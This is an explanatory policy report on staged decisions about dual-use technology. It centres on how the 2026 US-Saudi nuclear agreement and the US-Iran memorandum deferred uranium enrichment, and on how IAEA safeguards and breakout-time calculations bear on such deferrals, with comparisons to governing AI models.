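# Staged decisions on dual-use technology: interim measures, deferred capabilities and the case of AI

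## What does it mean to stage decisions on a dual-use technology?

Parties stage decisions on a dangerous technology when they settle what they can agree on now and leave the rest to a later date, a study or another round of talks. Two agreements of 2026 handled uranium enrichment this way, one between the United States and Saudi Arabia and one between the United States and Iran. Governments face a similar choice about which rules on artificial intelligence (AI) to settle now and which to leave until they know more or trust each other more.

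### The basic terms

The term *dual-use technology* has a narrow meaning in trade law and a wider one elsewhere. The European Union's export rules apply it to any item, including software, with both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, contrasts that kind of definition with a broader American one for research on pathogens, which covers risks to public health, crops, animals and the environment. The wider sense suits biology and AI better, because the feared user may be a small group rather than an army. In this sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian uses and uses that can cause mass harm. The standard example is uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power stations and can also make the core of a bomb.

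*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. One state's progress can prompt another to seek the same capability. In 2018, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. The remark appears in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), a detailed guide from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that is strongly critical of the deal.

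The *contested capability* is the part of a technology that the parties cannot agree on. For Washington and Riyadh, it was enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

An *interim measure* is a limited step that the parties take now and intend to maintain until a later decision, such as Iran's promise in June 2026 to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during negotiations. A *deferral* postpones the decision on the contested capability, as the Saudi agreement does by making enrichment wait for a two-year joint study. The two often come together, but parties can also defer a decision without agreeing on any interim measure.

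The *default* is what the parties may do if nobody makes the deferred decision. American law on nuclear cooperation contains two opposite defaults. An ordinary cooperation agreement takes effect if Congress does nothing during a 90-day review. If the president has exempted the agreement from one of the law's nonproliferation conditions, it takes effect only after Congress votes to approve it.

A *chokepoint* is an input that a capability requires and that few suppliers control. Equipment for making advanced computer chips is one candidate, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate its supply.

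*Verification* is how one party checks that another keeps its commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies commitments on nuclear material through *safeguards*, a system of accounting and inspections. The IAEA's *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* gives the example of the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, which is licensed to enrich uranium to at most 6% but uses a technology that could enrich it much further.

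### From uranium ore to fuel, or to a bomb

The nuclear fuel cycle is the chain of industrial steps that takes uranium from the mine to the reactor and then handles the used fuel. A mill turns the ore into a powder called yellowcake, which a conversion plant turns into a gas. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share, mostly with fast-spinning centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Another plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel. Used fuel from the reactor goes to disposal or to reprocessing, which recovers part of it for reuse, as the IAEA's *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2010) describes.

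Reactors that make electricity typically need uranium enriched to up to 5%, research reactors use up to 20%, and weapons-grade material is above 90%, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The same enrichment technology can reach all of these levels, and a rough count of atoms shows why that worries people so much. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 5% means removing about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5% to 20% means removing about 105 more, and going from 20% to 90% only about another 27. This count ignores losses and is only a guide to the real effort, but a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work needed to make bomb material.

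A bomb also needs less uranium as enrichment rises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts the amount for a first-generation weapon at about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. Getting enough such material is the hardest step for a would-be nuclear state, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021).

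A country can have nuclear power without any of this equipment. Some reactors, such as the Canadian Candu design, run on natural uranium (World Nuclear Association, *Uranium Enrichment*). Most countries whose reactors need enriched uranium buy it from abroad and receive it in sealed shipments (Winkie and Cohen, 2026, *Nuclear deal that would permit uranium enrichment by Saudi Arabia in limbo*). Negotiators can therefore stage the decision by approving the reactors and deferring the decision on enrichment, and the buyer still gets something useful.

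### How developers make and run an AI model

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called *model weights*. Producing them takes data, algorithms and *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips. For a language model, the data are mostly text. Training starts with weights that are close to random. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times, on thousands of chips in a data centre that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company.

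After this initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more compute when answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that improvements increasingly come from these later techniques, although adding compute to the initial training still helps.

Running the finished model also takes chips, but not the training data or a repeat of the training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called *open-weight models*, for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

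AI has no obvious counterpart to the enrichment plant, a separate facility that a country can do without. The same weights that help a student with chemistry may also help someone make a weapon. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but it may still have the ability, and CFG warned in 2024 that safety tests can miss risky capabilities that emerge after testing ends. This makes it harder to approve the useful capabilities while deferring the dangerous ones.

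### Four things a government can put off

Whether postponing a decision is neutral depends on what the parties have postponed, because that determines which rule applies in the meantime.

If the parties put off *permission* to acquire a capability, the default is no, and the capability stays off limits until somebody says yes. The nuclear agreement between the United States and South Korea opened a path to enrichment below 20%, but only if a high-level commission of the two countries agreed. Washington opposed South Korea's use of that option for years, until President Trump reversed the policy in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating how large the programme may be. The Saudi agreement has the same basic form, since enrichment requires both governments to agree in writing after the joint study. However, the Wall Street Journal has reported, according to the Arms Control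 Association, that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could after ten years enrich by itself or with another supplier. If the report is right, the default in that case would change from no to yes after ten years.

Putting off a *prohibition* has the opposite effect, because the capability stays legal until somebody bans it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium under safeguards, so a government that wants to rule out enrichment in another country has to get a separate promise from that country. The United Arab Emirates gave one in 2009, when it permanently renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with the United States, a commitment American legislators call the "gold standard". AI was in much the same position when CFG surveyed the rules in 2024. No widely accepted multilateral framework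 explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use, and no global rule required developers to test them, so developers could go ahead without waiting for anyone's decision.

Negotiators can also agree that a subject needs rules and leave the terms to later talks. This is the vaguest kind of deferral, because an agreement to talk doesn't itself set a default for what is allowed in the meantime. In the memorandum of June 2026, as read out by a US official and printed in Deccan Herald's *The 14-point draft of the US-Iran deal*, Iran and the United States agreed "to discuss the issue of enrichment" as they worked toward a final deal within 60 days, with an option to extend. Those words neither allow nor forbid enrichment. A different paragraph of the memorandum covers what Iran may do during the talks.

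That paragraph defers a state's *own development*. Iran undertook to maintain the current state of its nuclear programme until the final deal, and the United States undertook to impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. The default under a freeze like this is the programme as it stood when the freeze began, so the programme stops growing but the state keeps what it already has. In Iran's case, that included some 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA figure that WTOP gives, and Iran would start again from there if the freeze broke down.

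So delay can help either side. While permission is pending, the government that wants the capability needs the study to finish, and its opponent can win by stalling. If a ban is pending instead, the opponent needs a result and the government can wait. A freeze favors whichever party is happier with the situation when it starts. Anyone judging such an agreement should therefore consider what happens if the parties never return to the question, and who would be content with that.

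Part of a capability may also spread while the decision to allow it is still formally deferred. The Arms Control Association warns that sensitive information about enrichment could leak to Saudi Arabia during the joint study, before anyone has approved a plant. It is uncertain whether this would happen, because the governments have not published the detailed arrangements.

### Why governments defer

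Parties probably stage a decision most often because they disagree about it and want the rest of the deal anyway. American and Saudi officials discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade, and earlier attempts stalled because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or accept stricter IAEA inspections. The two sides reached an agreement in 2026 partly because the United States dropped those demands and partly because they moved the enrichment decision into a study.

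Sometimes governments don't know enough about the technology. The Saudi study has to identify suitable enrichment methods, and some candidates may first need further development in the United States. The uncertainty is greater with AI, because even the developers of a general-purpose model have trouble finding out everything it can do.

A crisis can force negotiators to decide in stages. The Iranian memorandum had to halt a war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and its negotiators left many of the most difficult issues, including how to wind down Iran's nuclear programme, to later talks. They probably could not have worked out detailed limits on enrichment first without prolonging the fighting.

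Governments may also lack the means to check a promise, and so have little reason to rely on one. CFG described proposals for AI chips that could confirm their own location or be switched off remotely, but chips in 2024 did not have these features, and adding them would take considerable money and time. Waiting for better tools is reasonable, but without them it is hard to see what the other side does in the meantime. The same problem can arise even where inspection methods exist, as it has with Iran. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (November 2026) described stalled talks and Iran's refusal to readmit nuclear inspectors while the war continued. Western officials were relying on intelligence reports for the probable location of much of the uranium.

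These reasons call for different work during the delay. If governments lack knowledge, somebody has to do the research, and if they lack a means of verification, somebody has to build one. A disagreement may need only time or a change of government, but it may also harden.

A deferred decision is lost when one of the options has disappeared by the time anyone returns to it. Governments cannot take back the knowledge of how to run centrifuges once a country's engineers have learned it, or recover the copies of a model by banning it after its developer has published the weights. The option to approve a technology can also be lost, because a study that never ends amounts to a refusal, even if nobody decided to refuse. What must be true for governments to put off a decision without losing it?

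## How did the 2026 Saudi and Iranian agreements put off the decision on enrichment?

Washington put off a decision on uranium enrichment twice in the summer of 2026. In June it left Iran's enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days, and in July it left Saudi Arabia's to a two-year joint study. The Saudi agreement contains a procedure for reaching the decision, while the Iranian memorandum had little more than a deadline. No final deal with Iran had followed by the start of December.

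### What Saudi Arabia gets first

Officials call the Saudi deal a "123 agreement", after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that sets the conditions for major nuclear trade. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July, as Davenport reported in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). The agreement runs for 30 years and authorises transfers of reactors, equipment, fuel-cycle information and low-enriched uranium. It forbids military use and requires Saudi Arabia to get American consent before reprocessing used fuel or transferring material to another country, according to a September brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank.

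The immediate benefit of the Saudi agreement would be reactors. Saudi Arabia wants two large ones at Duwaiheen, near its border with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and had already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for bids. The agreement now commits it to "qualified suppliers", a category that favours American firms, though the two governments can add others. The deal calls for American AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Arms Control Association doubts that the orders are certain. It is unclear what will happen to the existing bids, and no American company has sold India a reactor since Washington completed a nuclear agreement with that country in 2008, which also came with promises of reactor sales.

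### The steps before anyone enriches

The administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August, and Congress printed it as House Document 119-191. According to the passage the Arms Control Association quotes, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", but only after they complete a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. The study begins as soon as the agreement is in force. In it, the governments are to identify enrichment methods, consider the proliferation risks and consider whether the IAEA could apply safeguards. They then consult on transferring the technology and on the domestic approvals a transfer would need.

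Approval would at first cover enrichment up to 5%. The governments would have to complete another study, on a more enriched fuel that some advanced reactors use, before enrichment could go up to 20%. American centrifuge designs stay off limits throughout.

Much of the joint study concerns whether enrichment would be commercially feasible, but most of the dispute is about weapons. Even if the study finds that a plant would pay for itself, it could leave open whether Saudi Arabia should have one. A finding that the plant is uneconomic might not end Saudi interest either, since the energy minister said in 2023 that the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export. The economics don't look promising. A 2022 report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described known Saudi uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine, although a plant could run on imported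 uranium.

If the agreement took effect in mid-December 2026, the study would end in mid-December 2028, about five weeks before President Trump leaves office. Any delay would probably leave the decision to his successor. Even prompt approval would not produce a plant quickly, because the United States has very little civil enrichment capacity and its ban on Russian reactor fuel takes full effect after 2028.

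The Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, citing the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a "black box" plan in which American companies would run an enrichment plant on Saudi soil if both governments agreed. Saudi Arabia would get the enriched uranium without direct access to the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, in a black box or otherwise, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work. Saudi regulators and whoever prepared the country's declarations to the IAEA might need some information about the plant.

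Locating the plant in Saudi Arabia is a further weakness. Critics writing in the Washington Examiner (2026) note that Riyadh nationalised the American-owned oil company Aramco in 1980 and could do the same with an enrichment plant. They also cite A.Q. Khan, who learned centrifuge technology and stole blueprints while working at a Dutch enrichment facility in the 1970s. Khan's case supports a strict black box, which is meant to prevent the kind of access he had. Seizure is harder to prevent by design, because a government that took over the plant would have the machines, even if it needed time to learn how to run them.

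### What happens if the answer is no

Under the deal, nobody may enrich the uranium it covers without a further written agreement. This restriction applies only to uranium that comes from the United States under the deal, or that Saudi Arabia produces with equipment supplied under it. Saudi Arabia has some ore of its own and could look for centrifuges elsewhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it enrich under safeguards, so whether it may enrich uranium outside the deal depends on whether it has separately promised not to.

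Public accounts conflict on how long Saudi Arabia could be barred from enriching uranium. According to the Wall Street Journal, a negative study would keep it from enriching for only ten years. But in October, Matthew Napoli, a senior official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, warned that an independent Saudi enrichment capability would violate the agreement and endanger the whole partnership, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *واشنطن تحذر السعودية من تخصيب اليورانيوم المستقل وتهدد بوقف التعاون النووي*. The two accounts are consistent if Saudi Arabia accepted a ban that lapses after ten years. However, Napoli's reported remarks give no end date, and the answer may be in one of two side letters that the administration has classified.

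If the Journal is right, the ten-year term will also affect the decision after the study. A president with doubts about an American-run plant would have to weigh it against a later Saudi plant that Americans do not run and that the special US-Saudi safeguards would presumably not cover. That gives Washington a reason to approve the American-run plant even if the study is discouraging. Supporters fairly reply that Saudi Arabia can already legally enrich, so a ten-year wait is better than no agreement. Whether that defense is enough depends on whether Washington could have obtained a permanent renunciation. It had tried for more than a decade without success, so having no agreement is the more realistic comparison, though not necessarily the safer one.

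### The safeguards and the secret letters

The United States did not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that more than 140 states have accepted. Instead, the two governments wrote their own safeguards agreement. The IAEA would carry it out, and the agency's board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation starts. Saudi Arabia would give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle, a list of the "covered sites" where the joint work takes place, and a description of the buildings at those sites. Inspectors could enter a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there.

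These are real powers, but they apply only where the cooperation happens. The Arms Control Association reads the text as leaving out uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does by itself. If inspectors still had questions after visiting a covered site, the governments would have to consult the agency, but they do not appear to have promised access to any other site. So the agreement is better suited to monitoring a known plant than to finding a secret one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. His view deserves weight because his inspectors would do the work, but it does not close the gap for sites outside the cooperation.

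The side letters make all of this harder to judge. One reportedly deals with the preference for American suppliers, and the Arms Control Association suspects that the letters also contain the details of the black box and the ten-year wait. In September, several senior Democratic senators and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, asked the administration to declassify the letters, but it refused. Members of Congress can read them, but outside experts cannot check whether the default is to prohibit enrichment, to prohibit it for ten years or something else.

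### The UAE made the choice that Saudi Arabia has put off

The UAE permanently renounced enrichment in 2009, so it left no decision for later study. But it negotiated an agreement that permits a revision if a neighbour secures more permissive terms from Washington, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in September. The Congressional Research Service also concluded in November that the UAE could ask for an amendment, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

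It is unclear when that right would apply. Saudi Arabia does not yet have permission to enrich, but it has a route to permission, which the UAE gave up. But the congressional researchers pointed out that the UAE has no commitment to qualified suppliers and no bilateral safeguards agreement. Washington could therefore argue that the Saudi terms are stricter in some respects. If the UAE did press its claim, the Saudi deferral would have reopened the question of enrichment in the UAE before it was settled in Saudi Arabia.

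Other governments in the region refused to follow the UAE. Egypt and Türkiye considered American partnerships but objected to a permanent ban on enrichment and turned to Russia for their reactors, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. Jordan also resisted a ban and built a training reactor with South Korean help.

### Influence now, or an expectation later?

That history supports the administration's main argument. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the deal keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with Russia or China. Having American companies in the programme would also give Washington decades of influence that it would not have over a Russian or Chinese project.

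The argument that Saudi Arabia would turn to other suppliers is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Russia, China and the United States all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members have agreed not to export enrichment technology unless the buyer has the Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement. The rule isn't binding, but neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia such technology, despite existing nuclear ties. Russia's state company Rosatom also prefers to sell reactors together with a lifetime of fuel, and a Saudi enrichment plant would undercut those fuel sales. If the United States had refused enrichment, American companies might therefore have lost the reactor orders without Saudi Arabia getting centrifuges from another supplier.

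Critics reply that offering a pathway to enrichment tends to create an expectation that it will be allowed. An article in the Washington Examiner calls the study "a door left ajar" and argues that a favourable finding would end the restriction. This overstates the legal position, because both governments would still have to agree in writing. Bond (2026) reported for NPR that, according to a US government memo, the deal does not oblige Washington to transfer any fuel-cycle technology.

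An analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that the enrichment option has been integral to the bargain, and that the Biden administration's earlier offer also included some form of enrichment. If Riyadh signed partly for that option, it will probably treat a refusal after a favourable study as bad faith, whatever the text allows. By then it may also have large reactor contracts to withhold. Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment, which is accurate for now. Deferring the decision lets each side describe the same clause in the way its own public prefers.

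### Congress votes before the study

The Saudi agreement is an ordinary one, so it goes ahead unless Congress stops it. The 90-day period for doing so began only on 14 September, when the Senate returned from its summer recess. It ends on 13 December according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, or 14 December according to The Times of Israel. To block the agreement, both chambers must pass a resolution of disapproval, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each must vote to override the veto.

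Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced such a resolution on 15 October. They expected the Senate to vote on 3 December or the following week, and aides from both parties thought the result would be close. Merkley conceded that the House could not vote in time, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), and he accused the administration of timing the submission around the recesses. The sponsors mainly wanted to put senators on record. As of 4 December 2026, the outcome of the Senate vote was unknown, as was whether the agreement would take effect after the review.

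After the review ends, Washington and Riyadh must still exchange diplomatic letters before the agreement takes effect. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. Saudi Arabia insists on a path to a Palestinian state first, which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejects. If Trump holds to his demand, the dispute over Palestinian statehood could delay both the reactors and the study.

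Merkley and Markey also asked for a written promise that the administration would not transfer enrichment technology after the study without another congressional review and vote. The administration had not agreed by early December. Under the timetable, Congress gets its formal review before the study that is supposed to provide the facts. Congress could still pass a separate law restricting exports, as it did after the nuclear agreement with China, but it would probably have to override a veto.

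Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They could use legislation, oversight and budgets to make the U.S.-Saudi agreement difficult to carry out, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. This makes the promised decision less predictable for Saudi Arabia, because the officials who negotiated the path to enrichment may not be the ones who decide whether the kingdom can use it.

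### The Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, partly to destroy its ability to make a nuclear weapon. On 17 June senior American officials read the 14 points of a memorandum to reporters over the phone. Iran had not officially released the document, as CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) noted, so the public had only the American account of its terms.

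Some of the terms were to apply immediately. Both sides agreed to end military operations permanently, including in Lebanon, and Iran could export oil as soon as the memorandum was signed, under waivers from American sanctions. The nuclear terms put off more, freezing Iran's programme while the two sides negotiated over enrichment.

The memorandum did set dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum for the uranium that Iran had already enriched. Dilution means mixing highly enriched uranium with natural or other low-grade uranium to lower the share of uranium-235. If all of Iran's 441 kilograms were at 60%, diluting it to 5% would take about 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium. Iran could enrich the mixture again, but it would need working centrifuges and time, so dilution would lengthen its breakout time (the time it would need to make bomb material after deciding to do so) even if the two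 sides never agreed on future enrichment.

This was a sensible way to divide the problem, because the stock was the most urgent danger and the parties could specify what to do with it without first agreeing on whether Iran had a right to enrich. But oil revenue was to start at once, while the hardest nuclear questions were left for the final deal. Washington could threaten to end the waivers if Iran stalled, but it could not take back what Iran had already earned. Iran also had reason to worry, because if the waivers ended after it had diluted its uranium, that uranium would give it much less bargaining power.

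The bargain did not last long enough to show which side had the better position. When Trump announced the Saudi agreement on 22 July, five weeks after the officials had read out the memorandum, the Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that the war was still going on. The 60-day window, counted from 17 June, ended on 16 August. By November talks had stalled and Iran was still keeping inspectors out. In early December The Times of Israel wrote that Washington was struggling to find a way out of a nine-month war. It is unclear whether the governments extended the window, let it lapse or formally abandoned the memorandum.

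This leaves no agreement on enrichment and no inspectors to confirm the freeze. The IAEA also cannot supervise the dilution of uranium that its inspectors cannot reach. If the Saudi study failed, both governments would still have a written consent rule, but the Iranian talks left no comparable rule for Iran's enrichment because the memorandum had put off deciding on one.

### Each open question affects the other

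In 2018 the Saudi crown prince threatened to develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that an American intelligence assessment of September 2026 concluded that Riyadh had still not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. An unresolved Iranian programme therefore gives Saudi Arabia a reason to keep the enrichment option open. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran, in turn, was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to accept them.

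Iranian negotiators can point out that Washington has offered neighbouring Saudi Arabia a route to enrichment without the strictest inspections, and ask for the same. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, calls the comparison a "false equivalency" because, in his view, Iran is set on a bomb and the Saudi deal would not allow one. The two countries' records do differ, and there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations, but Iranian negotiators do not have to accept Cornyn's distinction. The Saudi and Iranian governments may also prefer to wait and see what the other gets, which would make each deferral harder to end than it would be alone.

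| | US-Saudi agreement | US-Iran memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Terms for 30 years of nuclear trade; safeguards at sites of joint work | End of fighting; oil exports; a freeze on the nuclear programme; dilution as the minimum for enriched uranium |
| What it defers | Enrichment to 5%, and later perhaps to 20% | Future enrichment and the rest of a final nuclear deal |
| Who decides | Both governments, in writing; no second review by Congress promised | Both governments, in a final deal |
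| By when | After a two-year study that starts when the agreement takes effect; no deadline for the decision itself | Within 60 days, unless both sides extend |
| Default | No enrichment of uranium under the agreement; reportedly, Saudi Arabia may enrich independently after ten years if the study is negative | The programme stays as it is during the talks; no agreed rule on enrichment if they fail |
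| Position on 4 December 2026 | Result of the Senate vote unknown; review period still running; letters not yet exchanged | No final deal; war unfinished; formal status of the memorandum unclear |

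## How can inspectors check a nuclear programme while a decision is pending?

A government can accept a delay in deciding about enrichment if it would find out in time that the other side had gone ahead without waiting. Inspectors can check this because a nuclear bomb in practice needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and they can weigh both materials and send samples to a laboratory. Making either material takes specialised plants, and a country that starts from natural uranium also needs considerable time. Outsiders can therefore begin to assess how close a country is to a bomb by establishing how much material it has and where.

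### From declaration to report

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which they declare their nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. Under the original rule, a country normally had to supply the design information 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material. A later rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the country decides to build. This can give other governments years of extra notice, which matters a lot for a deferral. Iran stopped applying the later rule in February 2021. It is the only country with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the rule, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*.

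The next step is material accounting. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. If a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 4,000 and ships 3,900, it should have 1,100 left. If the inspectors find 1,095, then 5 kilograms are unaccounted for.

A 5-kilogram gap in a plant's accounts does not prove that anyone took material, because no measurement is exact. If the plant received 4,000 kilograms and its measurements could be off by 0.5% of that, the error could be as large as 20 kilograms. At a plant ten times the size, the error could reach 200 kilograms, which is more than the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Accounting alone therefore works less well as plants get bigger.

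Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal is intact, they know that nobody has opened the container and need not measure its contents again. Cameras record who moved what. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". A long enough loss of oversight destroys it, as The Korea Times (2026) explained in a report on Iran.

Inspectors then visit the plant to check the records against the material and the building against its declared design. In Iran they did this almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces and sending the wipes to a laboratory, which tests them for traces of nuclear material. Traces of uranium enriched to 20% at a plant with a 5% limit would need explaining. Sampling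 is therefore a good check on a cap like the one in the Saudi agreement, although it gives little idea of how much material is involved.

Finally, the IAEA's director general reports its findings to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA has no power to stop a country from doing anything. Its safeguards deter cheating only if governments expect early detection and then act on it.

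### How much material, and how soon?

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure includes an allowance for losses during manufacture, so it is larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction. For highly enriched uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, and a significant quantity is about 25 kilograms, the amount in about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

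The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition, which said that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match this conversion time. The last column of the table gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
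|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in other unused forms | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

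The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time in the first two rows, so in the worst case inspectors could meet it and still discover the loss only after the material had been converted for use in a bomb. But the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They are based on the assumption that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, which few countries would have done.

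The large difference between the rows for highly enriched and low-enriched uranium matters more for negotiators, because inspectors have only days or weeks to detect a diversion of the first and months to detect a diversion of the second. If an interim measure lets a country keep only low-enriched uranium, inspectors can check it with fairly ordinary methods. If the country keeps highly enriched uranium, they have to be there nearly all the time.

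### Would the warning come in time?

Detection is only useful if it leaves time to do something. The timely-warning condition puts this as a sum:

*detection time + response time < breakout time*

For enrichment, analysts usually measure breakout time as the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. If inspectors need one month to detect a violation, and other governments need three months to agree on a response and carry it out, the response takes effect after four months. That leaves eight months to spare if breakout takes twelve months, but if breakout takes two months, the country has enough material for a bomb two months before the response takes effect.

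Better inspections would not be enough in the second case, because a three-month response is too slow for a two-month breakout even if inspectors raise the alarm on the first day. The governments would have to respond faster or make breakout take longer, for example by getting the country to dilute its stock, send it abroad or dismantle centrifuges. If breakout took twelve months, detection could take up to nine and the governments would still have time to respond. When breakout time is short, negotiators need limits on the programme first, although they sometimes treat limits and inspections as alternatives.

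Breakout time can also shrink while the decision is pending. If a country may keep adding to its stock and its machines during a two-year study, its breakout time could fall steadily from twelve months to two. It would reach four months after about 19 months. For the last five months of the study, the warning would come too late, even though the inspectors were working as well as they did at the start. A deferral that lasts years therefore needs a cap on what the country may build in the meantime, or a date at which the parties recalculate breakout time.

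The response time is the least certain number in the calculation because it depends on politics. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not refer the matter to the Security Council until September 2026, almost 15 months later. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the finding, in an operation it must have prepared well before. Neither response got inspectors back into the places that matter most. A negotiator who assumes a response time of three months should be able to say who would act, what they would do and whether it would be likely to work.

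### What ordinary safeguards miss

These checks depend on inspectors knowing where to look. A comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but for decades the IAEA concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. A government could pass every inspection at those sites and run a secret plant elsewhere. The discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and other countries with comprehensive agreements exposed this weakness in the early 1990s.

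The agency responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, which individual countries can adopt. Ordinary safeguards procedures do not apply to uranium mining or ore processing, and they start in full only once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making. Under the protocol, a country must also give information about its uranium mines and ore-processing plants. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places outside the usual list of declared facilities, so they can follow up inconsistencies.

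If a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities, provided the evidence supports it. It first did so in 1999. The country benefits because the agency can then reduce routine inspections at some facilities and accept taking longer to detect any diversion of material there.

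The protocol does not let inspectors search any building they like, and a determined government might still hide something from them. But without it, a secret site has no inspection schedule at all, so the detection time in the timely-warning sum could be years, or detection might never happen. This weakness is especially serious during a deferral. If the parties have agreed that nobody will build an enrichment plant yet, inspectors have no plant to inspect and mainly need to check that none exists elsewhere.

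### Can bilateral safeguards replace the Additional Protocol?

The Trump administration argues that the safeguards it negotiated with Saudi Arabia are an adequate substitute for the protocol. When he signed the deal, Energy Secretary Wright said it upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", as AP reported in July 2026.

Part of the argument is sound. The notice periods for inspecting joint work sites match those in the model protocol. If Saudi Arabia eventually got an American-run enrichment plant, inspectors with those powers would have a good chance of detecting enrichment beyond the limit.

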